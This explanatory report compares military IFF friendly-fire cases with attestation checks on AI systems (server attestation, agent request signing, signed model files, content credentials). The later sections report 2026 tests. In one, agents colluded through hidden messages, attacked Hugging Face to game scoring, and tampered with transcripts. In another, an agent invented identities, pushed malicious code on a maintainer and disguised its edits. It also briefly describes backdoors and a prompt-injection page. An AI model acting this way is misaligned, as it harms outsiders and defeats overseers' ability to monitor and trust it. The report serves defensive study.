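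"Unknown" was a reasonable label for what the crew could see. They then made a second mistake by identifying the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times, observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew was identifying aircraft by elimination, as the wartime Navy had, but with wrong information about where the friendly aircraft were.

Investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the carrier's group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised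 the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems.

The mistake also took a long time to stop. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer running the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts most of the blame on this lack of shared training and on sailors who did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.

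### A wrong code and an unanswered mode over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. Commanders had issued two mode 1 codes, one for use inside the zone and one for outside it. The helicopters were inside the zone but sending the code for outside it. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same, and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

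Major General James Andrus, who led the Air Force inquiry, concluded that this wrong code had prevented the F-15s from getting a mode 1 reply. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, disagreed. Its report *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) endorsed a later Air Force analysis of the settings the lead pilot remembered using. With those settings, the F-15 should have displayed any mode 1 or mode 2 reply, whatever its code, on two of the four attempts the pilot described. The helicopters' mode 2 codes were correct, and an American AWACS radar aircraft was receiving mode 1 and mode 2 replies from the helicopters while the F-15s reported none.

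The case therefore looks like a friendly aircraft sending an invalid reply in good faith, but that does not explain the silence, and nobody has explained it since. Tests on the lead F-15's interrogator found no fault that would have stopped it displaying the replies. The crash and fire destroyed one helicopter's transponder and damaged the other so badly that a laboratory could confirm only that it had been switched on.

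The encrypted mode 4 exchange is even harder to explain. The lead pilot received a friendly reply on the first attempt, but only for about a second. Two more attempts by the lead pilot and one by the second pilot got no reply. Andrus suggested several possible causes, including wrong settings in the fighters, overlapping replies from two helicopters flying close together, and mountains blocking the signal. The lead pilot later attributed the brief reply to an "anomaly" in the system.

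That brief reply should have outweighed the three silences. Suppose, for illustration, that friendly helicopters flying low among mountains answer a mode 4 challenge only one time in four, and that a fault makes an enemy give a false friendly reply one time in a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance of one reply followed by three silences is about 10.5 percent for a friend (0.25 × 0.75³) and about 1 percent for an enemy (0.01 × 0.99³). With these invented figures, the sequence is about eleven times as likely to come from a friend.

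The pilots strongly believed at first that no friendly aircraft were there. The F-15s normally entered the zone first and searched it before any other allied aircraft arrived, and nobody had told their pilots about the helicopters. If they put the chance that the contacts were friendly at one in a hundred, the same replies would have raised it to about one in ten. That is too low to call the helicopters friendly, but it is more than enough reason to ask somebody before firing.

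The pilots flew closer to identify the helicopters by sight, as the rules required, so the silence did not lead directly to the shooting. Each made one pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and mistook the Black Hawks, which had fuel tanks on their wings, for Iraqi Hind helicopters carrying weapons. The second pilot could not positively identify them and did not say so. The two-part test in the previous section would not have prevented the shooting, because the pilots thought they had a "positive hostile".

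The fighter pilots had plenty of time for a second look. The helicopters were threatening nobody and were so slow that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone, according to the officer directing the day's flights. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks had flown into the area, but did not mention them when the fighters twice reported unknown contacts. Orders also required the pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack, but they did not contact that officer. The pilots' commander told GAO that rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, had contributed to the haste.

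### A civil reply that did not protect an airliner

Iran Air Flight 655's transponder was replying in the correct civilian mode when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot the plane down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time.

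The ship picked up the airliner's mode 3 reply, but an operator also picked up a military reply in mode 2. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) attributes the mode 2 reply to an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the equipment to read replies from the area around the airfield, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless somebody moved it by hand. The crew therefore matched a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft. They also knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both modes, so the airliner's correct civil reply did not make them doubt the match.

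The airliner was in danger even without this mistake, because the crew of the Vincennes had first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the case in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and thought the crew would probably have acted no differently if they had never identified the plane as an F-14. If that is right, the first label did more harm than the wrong reply.

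Crowe argued that an attacker might hide its identity by sending a civil reply or none. On 18 April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships had sent no IFF reply in any mode all day. Crowe's argument is a sound reason not to trust a mode 3 reply. But if a ship's crew disregards civil replies and treats silence as a warning sign, no IFF reply an airliner can send will clear it of suspicion.

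The Vincennes crew also took the airliner's radio silence as a warning sign. According to Cox, the ship sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilots were using. UPI (1988) reported the findings of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, whose investigators counted four challenges on the international frequency, including one from the frigate USS Sides. They said the airliner's crew may not have been monitoring that frequency early in the flight, or may not have realised that the challenges were meant for them.

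Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, interpreted the silence differently. His crew also sent warnings and got no reply. He then had the ship's missile radar pointed at the aircraft, because a fighter pilot would have a receiver to detect it and would probably react. The aircraft kept climbing steadily, and in this test the lack of a response suggested that it was harmless. The Sides also detected none of the radar signals that an F-14 would give off. Carlson concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had better information, so he did not pass on his conclusion.

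On the Vincennes, other errors made the F-14 identification seem more convincing. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because of its delay and a time-zone change. Captain Will Rogers asked for an update using the aircraft's old track number, which the computer had since given to a US Navy jet. He was told that the contact was descending, as if to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the airliner was climbing and inside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the first official account had described it as diving and outside the corridor.

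Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got the "clear evidence" needed to show that the aircraft had not come to join the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This reverses the test that requires evidence of hostility before firing. Airline pilots who do not know that anyone suspects them have little chance of proving their innocence in five minutes. Fogarty nevertheless found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. Other naval officers disagreed, including captains at the scene who had correctly recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

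### When the silent aircraft was dangerous

Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had twice radioed the aircraft to ask who it was, but the pilot had not identified himself. The ship did not fire at the jet, and its automatic anti-missile gun was still on standby.

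The Stark's crew correctly took the jet to be Iraqi, as an American radar aircraft had already reported. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the crew misjudged what the pilot was about to do, which IFF cannot show. The unanswered calls did not justify shooting the jet down, but they were a good reason to switch on the gun and prepare the ship's other defences, which would not have harmed an innocent aircraft.

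The Stark attack led the United States to revise its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. In September 1987, it also reissued a notice warning pilots in the Gulf that ignoring a request for identification could put them at risk. These changes gave silence more weight, and the crew of the Vincennes were working under them ten months later. Crowe cited both changes in explaining the decision to fire, though they do not prove that the Stark attack caused the loss of the airliner.

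On 11 September 2001, hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four airliners they seized and changed the code on the fourth. Controllers had no transponder replies to follow when American Airlines Flight 77 turned back towards Washington. They lost track of it, and other controllers did not spot it for more than half an hour.

These silences were stronger evidence of trouble than the silence of a glider that has never carried a transponder. If an airliner's transponder has been replying all morning and then stops, either something has failed or someone aboard has switched it off. If the airliner also leaves its route and its pilots stop talking, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely, although a severe electrical fault could still cause all three. Controllers had good reason to raise the alarm and send fighters to look. Shooting was a separate decision, because the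 hijacked aircraft were carrying passengers.

### Two friendly-fire losses in 2026

Two recent incidents may belong with the first four cases, but the published evidence does not yet show that anyone misread a missing reply. On 2 March 2026, early in the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible and that it was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a missing transponder signal would still be "not a basis to engage those aircraft".

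Iranian pilots later said on state television that their own air raid had confused the Kuwaitis. Binnie (2026) reported their claim in June in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, along with an uncorroborated report that a single Kuwaiti jet had shot down all three aircraft. Neither account explains how the Kuwaiti pilot identified the targets.

Even less is known about the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a failed identification, a weapon aimed at the wrong track or something else. It was not clear whether anything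 had hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

### What turned a missing reply into a shootdown

In the four cases that investigators have explained in detail, a missing or misread reply did harm in combination with other failures.

| Case | What the crew thought it was | What could have corrected them | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
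| Iran Air 655, 1988 | F-14 fighter | The steady climb, or the view from USS Sides | Less than five minutes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Iraqi attack helicopters | The AWACS crew, or a second look | Plenty |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | The battalion's wider air picture | About one minute |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Several signs that the jets were friendly | Enough, according to investigators |

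Time pressure is a good explanation only for the shootdowns of the Tornado and the airliner. The F-15 pilots could have waited, and the Navy decided that the Gettysburg's crew could have worked out the truth in the time they had. The threat criteria also varied. Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, and the Vincennes's crew began by assuming the aircraft was hostile. Over Iraq, the criteria were stricter and required a visual identification, which the pilots carried out badly.

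The most consistent problem was a wrong idea of who else was in the sky. The F-15 pilots thought there were no friendly aircraft in the zone, the Gettysburg's crew thought their jets had landed, and the Vincennes's crew found no airliner in the timetable. The Patriot crew had too little contact with headquarters to know much about nearby traffic. In each case somebody else had the missing information or could have obtained it. A crew that expects no friendly aircraft will tend to read an unanswered challenge as confirmation of an enemy.

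These cases cannot show how often crews misread silence. Investigators write long reports when someone shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, but rarely when a crew holds fire and a silent contact turns out to be harmless. They also rarely write them about silent aircraft that prove hostile but hurt no one.

### What the inquiries recommended

After the loss of the Tornado, whose IFF fault had gone undetected, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. This check would detect a transponder that passed its ground test but failed as the aircraft left. It would miss one that failed an hour later, so the commander also recommended changing the Tornado's equipment to trigger a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. A crew who saw the warning could use the procedure for returning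 without IFF.

American commanders in northern Iraq introduced a similar check soon after the Black Hawk shootdown. Before entering the zone, every allied aircraft had to get spoken confirmation that its mode 4 reply was working. The commanders also gave fighter pilots more ways to recognise a helicopter that did not answer. Daily orders listed the Black Hawks' flight times, and the helicopters carried radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. New rules of engagement also restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters.

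The Gettysburg investigation led to changes on the challenger's side. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, according to The War Zone. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. Better software will reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear silent, but the Gettysburg's operators also needed to know that their IFF was unreliable that night. Earlier shifts had seen it fail, but that information had not reached the operators.

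After the airliner was shot down, Crowe recommended that Aegis screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Pentagon also planned psychological tests to check that operators were ready for combat, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. A clearer screen might have exposed the mistake about the airliner's altitude, but it would not have changed the label "unidentified assumed hostile", which Crowe did not criticise.

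The RAF board criticised the criteria that led Patriot to classify the Tornado as a missile. Because Patriot belonged to the US Army, the board could only recommend sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

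## What does an attestation check on an AI system prove?

A passed attestation check shows what software a system has loaded, or who holds the key that signed for it, but not how the system will behave. In two tests in July 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders even though the people running the agents knew which company had developed them. An attestation check would probably not have flagged either case.

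Verifying an AI system can mean four different things. A customer may want to check the server that runs a model. A website may want to know who operates an agent that contacts it. An engineer may want to know whether anyone has altered a downloaded model file, and a newspaper may want to know which program produced an image. Each check has its own method, and passing one doesn't imply passing the others. For example, a correctly signed model file can run on a server whose owner reads every prompt.

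### Checking the server

Suppose a hospital wants to send patients' records to an AI model on a rented server. The cloud company controls the server, so its staff could normally read anything in the memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The server's main processor (CPU) creates a protected virtual machine, a kind of computer within the computer. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the staff and software that run the rest of the server.

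Most of a large model's calculations run on the graphics processor (GPU), a separate chip from the CPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

The hospital can't see any of this from outside, so it needs evidence. The usual terms for collecting and checking it come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the Internet's technical standards. The server is the "attester", a "verifier" checks the server's evidence, and the "relying party", here the hospital, acts on the result.

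The server starts building this evidence when it is switched on. A small program in read-only memory measures the next program before starting it. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. The second program then measures the operating system. Because each layer measures the next before starting it, a program can't change the record of itself. Designers can extend this chain to the software that runs the AI model and to the model file.

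The check itself then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that the server could not have predicted.
2. The server signs its measurements and the nonce together, using a key that the hardware protects.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, which describe the software it accepts.
4. The verifier issues a signed result, and the hospital decides whether to send the records.

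Several companies may share this work. Intel (2026) describes the process for a server with an Intel CPU and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. Software on the server collects evidence from the protected virtual machine and the GPUs, and sends it to Intel's verification service. Intel checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own.

A customer can also ask for a check on the GPU alone, but Intel warns that this is not a complete solution. The GPU could be genuine while the machine around it copies the records before they reach the chip.

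The relying party can automate its decision. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a server that receives an encrypted model. The verifier releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes. This check can protect the model's owner from whoever runs the server.

### What the result contains

Intel publishes a sample result for a server whose GPUs have passed. The main entries for each GPU are simple:

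| Entry | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | True | The GPU produced this report in answer to this challenge |
| Signature verified | True | The signature on the report is valid |
| Certificate status | Good | Nobody has revoked the certificate behind that signature |
| Measurements | Success | The measurements match the reference values |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU was set to start only approved firmware |
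| Debugging | Disabled | Nobody can use debugging tools to look inside |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | The version of the software that controls the GPU |

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the nonce and measurement entries just as narrowly. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says GPU attestation establishes that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software built into the chip.

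None of the GPU entries identifies the AI model or describes its behaviour. If the server's designers extended the chain of measurements to the model file, a verifier could also confirm which model the server had loaded, but not how that model would behave.

The meaning of a pass also depends on who wrote the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier's list defines what counts as good. A server running an approved driver will pass even if the driver has a security flaw that nobody has noticed.

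For the GPU, most of this depends on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, runs the service that checks it, and signs the reference values. NVIDIA hosts those values outside its customers' systems so that an intruder on a customer's server can't edit them. Intel offers a way to check GPU evidence locally, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status. The hospital therefore learns that the GPU is running what NVIDIA believes it should be running.

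The result also describes the server at a particular time. The nonce proves that the server signed the evidence after the challenge arrived, but the measurements may be much older. A server that measured its operating system when it started in March can sign those measurements with a new nonce in June. If an intruder has changed the running program since March without a restart, the old measurements may still match the expected values. The server's state could also change just after the check.

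An attestation check also depends on the security of the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the key, or the process that puts it on the device, can forge attestation evidence. Researchers have done this with keys they extracted from commercial processors.

### How this resembles an IFF challenge

The exchange with the server works much like a mode 4 or mode 5 challenge. In both cases, the challenger sends something new, and only equipment with the right key can produce the matching answer, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded reply.

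A server may also have a good reason not to answer, because its evidence could show an attacker that it is running old firmware with a known weakness. Birkholz and colleagues therefore allow the server to require the verifier to prove its own identity first. Similarly, a mode 4 transponder checks that a challenge is genuine before replying.

In mode 4, the interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key, so an enemy who captures either device has the key. Attestation generally uses a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the server's hardware, and the verifier needs only the public one. An attacker who breaks into the verifier could issue false results but could not forge evidence from the server.

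A correct mode 4 reply marks an aircraft as a member of friendly forces, whereas a correct attestation reply shows that certain software is running on genuine hardware, which could belong to anyone. An attacker can rent a confidential-computing server as easily as a hospital can. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. To enforce this, the company needs to know which device is connecting as well as what it is running.

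Trustworthiness is a quality of a system, while trust is a choice someone makes about it. Attestation gives the relying party, such as a hospital, evidence of trustworthiness. The hospital still has to decide whether to trust the system, as a ship's captain has to decide whether to trust a contact after the operator reports its reply to an IFF challenge.

### Agents that sign their web requests

Some AI agents visit websites for their users, for example to compare prices or book a table. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a line of text that contains the program's name. Any program can copy that line, as an enemy could have copied the US Navy's rotating rods.

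A digital signature is much harder to copy. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the IETF published in 2024, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, a later IETF project, applies it to bots and AI agents. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its web domain. The agent adds that domain, the time and an expiry time to each request, and signs these together with the address of the site it is visiting. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

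Unlike an IFF interrogator, the website normally sends no challenge. The agent signs its request without waiting for one, which saves time. But someone who obtains a signed request may be able to send it to the same site again before it expires, unless the site keeps track of the requests it has accepted.

A pass shows that someone with access to the operator's private key signed those parts of the request, for that site, at about that time. It does not show which model the agent is using or who gave it instructions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate several things that people often combine under "identity":

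- the trained model
- the agent, meaning the model together with its instructions and tools
- the particular copy of the program that is running
- the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it

An attacker can change what the agent does without touching the model or the key. A web page may contain hidden text that tells visiting agents to ignore their instructions and send their user's data elsewhere. An agent that follows this text will still produce a valid signature on its next request.

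The check is even less informative when many agents share a credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. Only 21.9 percent treat each agent as having its own identity. If ten agents use one key and one of them deletes a customer's files, the key alone can't show which one did it.

If a user authorises one agent, which then hands part of the job to another, each step should pass on the same permissions or fewer. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a service check the whole chain of delegation. The service may be able to confirm who sent the request but not whether the original user allowed it.

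*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's current state as well as its identity. Before two agents work together, one challenges the other to sign a fresh nonce along with its credentials and to give evidence of its state, such as its workload and the context it is working with. In trials on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees came to less than a dollar.

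They added the second part because an agent can pass an identity check and then mislead others about its abilities. They cite the security company Trustwave's analysis of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. In A2A, agents advertise what they can do on "agent cards". A malicious agent could exaggerate on its card and win most of the available tasks without lying about who it is.

A check on the agent's state could expose some lies of this kind. But an agent can report its workload and context truthfully, accept a task and then do something harmful. Xu and colleagues define a system as secure if forging an identity or a state is nearly impossible, so an agent like this would not break their system's guarantee.

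### Signed model files

Developers often distribute a model as files that hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who hosts or copies the files could replace them. To let users detect this, a developer can compute a hash of each file, list the hashes in a manifest, and sign the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a format and free software for doing so.

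The user's computer hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature. A pass shows that the files are exactly the ones the key's holder signed. The holder may be the developer or someone who stole the developer's key.

The signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the training data contained something harmful. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the backdoor was there when the developer signed the files, the signature will still be valid.

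Developers often also publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description. If the developer includes the card in the signed manifest, a reader can confirm who issued it, though its statements may still be wrong.

A signed model file doesn't show which model a remote server is running. A company can publish a correctly signed model and answer its customers' questions with a different one. Customers could detect the switch only if the server's attestation covered the model file and they compared the attested hash with that of the published model.

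### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for recording where an image, video or other file came from. These records, called Content Credentials, concern the AI system's output, and a reader can check them without contacting the system.

When a program creates an image, it writes a list of statements about the image, such as "made with generative AI" and the name of the program. It adds a hash of the image and signs the whole record. The hash ties the record to that image, so the check fails if someone changes the image or moves the record to another one. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record that refers back to the old one, so the file carries a history of its changes.

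A pass shows that a particular signer made the statements in the record and that nobody has altered the file or the record since. The statements could still be false. If a photographer used a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a fake image on a screen, the camera would produce a valid record, because the photograph of the screen is genuine.

A pass also doesn't mean that a human made the file, since an AI-generated image with an accurate label passes too. The record is useful to the newspaper because it names someone who vouched for the image's origin, but the editor still has to decide whether to believe them.

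### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. An agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in.

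Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), these agents found traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there by creating folders. Roughly 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

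The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags within hours. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them for obtaining a flag improperly, so they did not rely on this method. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

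OpenAI had developed these models and launched the agents itself, so it knew whose they were. An attestation check on the servers would probably have passed, because the trouble did not begin with altered software. The agents could send their messages using their permission to install packages, so they didn't need stolen credentials.

An operator might try to fill this gap by recording what each agent does. That record needs the same protection as a measurement, because attestation works only if a program can't interfere with the component that measures it. The agents in this test developed a way to run one command while their transcript showed another. METR found successful small-scale tampering, and none on a larger scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The figure is approximate because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

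### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

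In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

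AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some agents also had faulty instructions, which led them to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would do such things in ordinary use. But faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

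AISI knew which model it was running and who had made it, but the maintainer saw only the invented people. A signature from the agent's operator would have helped the maintainer, but an agent that is inventing identities has no reason to attach one. One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did, so even a correct link between an account and an agent would have become wrong within days.

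### From identity to behaviour

Military forces can infer from a correct IFF reply that a pilot is very unlikely to attack them on purpose, because the pilot belongs to their own organisation, with its orders, training and punishments. They can infer less from identifying an aircraft outside that organisation, such as the Iraqi jet that the USS Stark's crew identified correctly before it fired on them.

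How reliably one can infer an AI system's behaviour from its identity depends largely on how well people have tested the software. If an evaluator tests a model and publishes its hash, a relying party can use attestation to confirm that a server has loaded the same model and that the results apply to it. A check that covers all the software on the server could also reveal whether the operator has switched off the safety filters. A hash of the model file alone would not reveal this if the filters run as separate programs.

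The same model can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. An attestation check on the model file would have given the same result in all 43. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so checking an agent's credentials cannot establish how it will act.

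This also means that a short test can easily miss misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in nine runs out of 43 and each run is independent. An evaluator who tries it five times has about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, or (34/43)⁵. If it misbehaves in one run out of 35, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the chance is about 87 percent. These figures are illustrative, because the real runs were not fully independent: some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

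Asking the model does not solve this either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the AISI exercise and questioned the model about what it was doing. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

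## Why do harmless AI systems fail these checks?

Most AI agents cannot pass a signature check because their makers haven't given them a way to sign. At the end of 2025, only one of 30 prominent agents signed its web requests, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Other harmless systems fail because somebody has updated their software, a website has removed their credentials, or the verifier is faulty. Some operators choose not to identify themselves.

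Few of these causes have a published failure rate. The best figures are for agents that do not sign and AI-generated images that arrive without a label.

### Agents that do not sign

The AI Agent Index is a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, who read the public documentation for 30 widely used agents as it stood on 31 December 2025. The only agent they found that signs its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which signs every one, according to the Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page. They did not test the agents, so they could have missed one whose maker had not mentioned signing.

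Weaker forms of identification were also uncommon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the paper behind the survey, counts seven agents whose makers publish a stable program name and a list of network addresses that websites can check. Six agents use a program name like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

Some agents look like human users without trying to, because they run in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer and share its IP address. Others do try to avoid detection. The makers of Browser Use, for example, advertise that it can get around anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Even then, the user may only want something harmless, such as a cheap flight.

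More companies adopted signing in 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the count. On 4 May, Google published instructions for checking its agents' signatures. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced that month that it signs requests from its bots and agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* had already listed Vercel, Shopify and Visa as adopters in October 2025. Such lists are hard to compare with the Index because a company can adopt the scheme by only checking other companies' signatures.

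*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven browsing agents and named four that do not take part in the scheme: Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. Atlas is an OpenAI product, like ChatGPT Agent, so a missing signature reveals little even about the company that made the agent.

The same agent may also sign one request and not the next. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company signs only some of its agents' requests, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well. The signing scheme was still a draft on 1 September 2026, when Meunier and Major (2026) set out a new version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

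All these figures count products or companies, not visits. If one popular agent signs all its requests, signed requests could be a large share of agent traffic even though most agents never sign. Prosopo (2026), another bot-detection company, says few organisations have measured even the share of their traffic that comes from self-declared agents.

### Machines that cannot attest

A gaming PC running a downloaded open-weight model (one whose weights are public) normally has no protected virtual machine and no graphics chip that supports attestation. The model file may be identical to the one on an attested server, and the owner can confirm this by comparing hashes, but the owner can't prove to anyone else which file the PC has loaded.

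Some older machines fail attestation because the verifier's software doesn't support their security chip, even if the chip works properly. Keylime, a free attestation program, relies on a TPM, a chip that stores keys and signs measurements. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* says that almost all current systems have a TPM, but that an old machine probably has version 1.2, which Keylime does not support.

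No one seems to have published a count of AI models running on machines that cannot attest. Open-weight models would be hard to count because their developers cannot see where most downloaded copies end up.

### Updates that look like tampering

A server with the right hardware can still fail after routine maintenance. When an administrator installs a security patch, the patched files have new hashes, which do not match the verifier's list of approved software. The server fails the check until somebody updates the list, even though the patch made it safer. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that verifiers cannot distinguish this from a malicious change, because in both cases they receive only a different hash.

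*PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment on Keylime in which unexpected operating-system updates caused honest machines to fail. The experimenters also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. There is no comparable rate of false alarms for servers that run AI models.

Keylime's verifier sends out a revocation notice when it classifies a machine as untrusted. When this happens after a routine patch, the verifier has only found a file that is not on its list. Somebody chose the label "untrusted" in advance for every such mismatch, whatever its cause.

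Software publishers can reduce these false alarms by signing the hashes of their files. The verifier can then check who issued an update and accept new files from publishers it trusts without waiting for a new list. *A practical approach* describes such a system, which relies on publishers to guard their keys.

NVIDIA is well placed to avoid the problem with its own drivers and firmware, because it also publishes the reference values and can release them with each update. Reference values are harder to keep current for an ordinary Linux server, because its software comes from many publishers with different release schedules.

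### Signatures that break by accident

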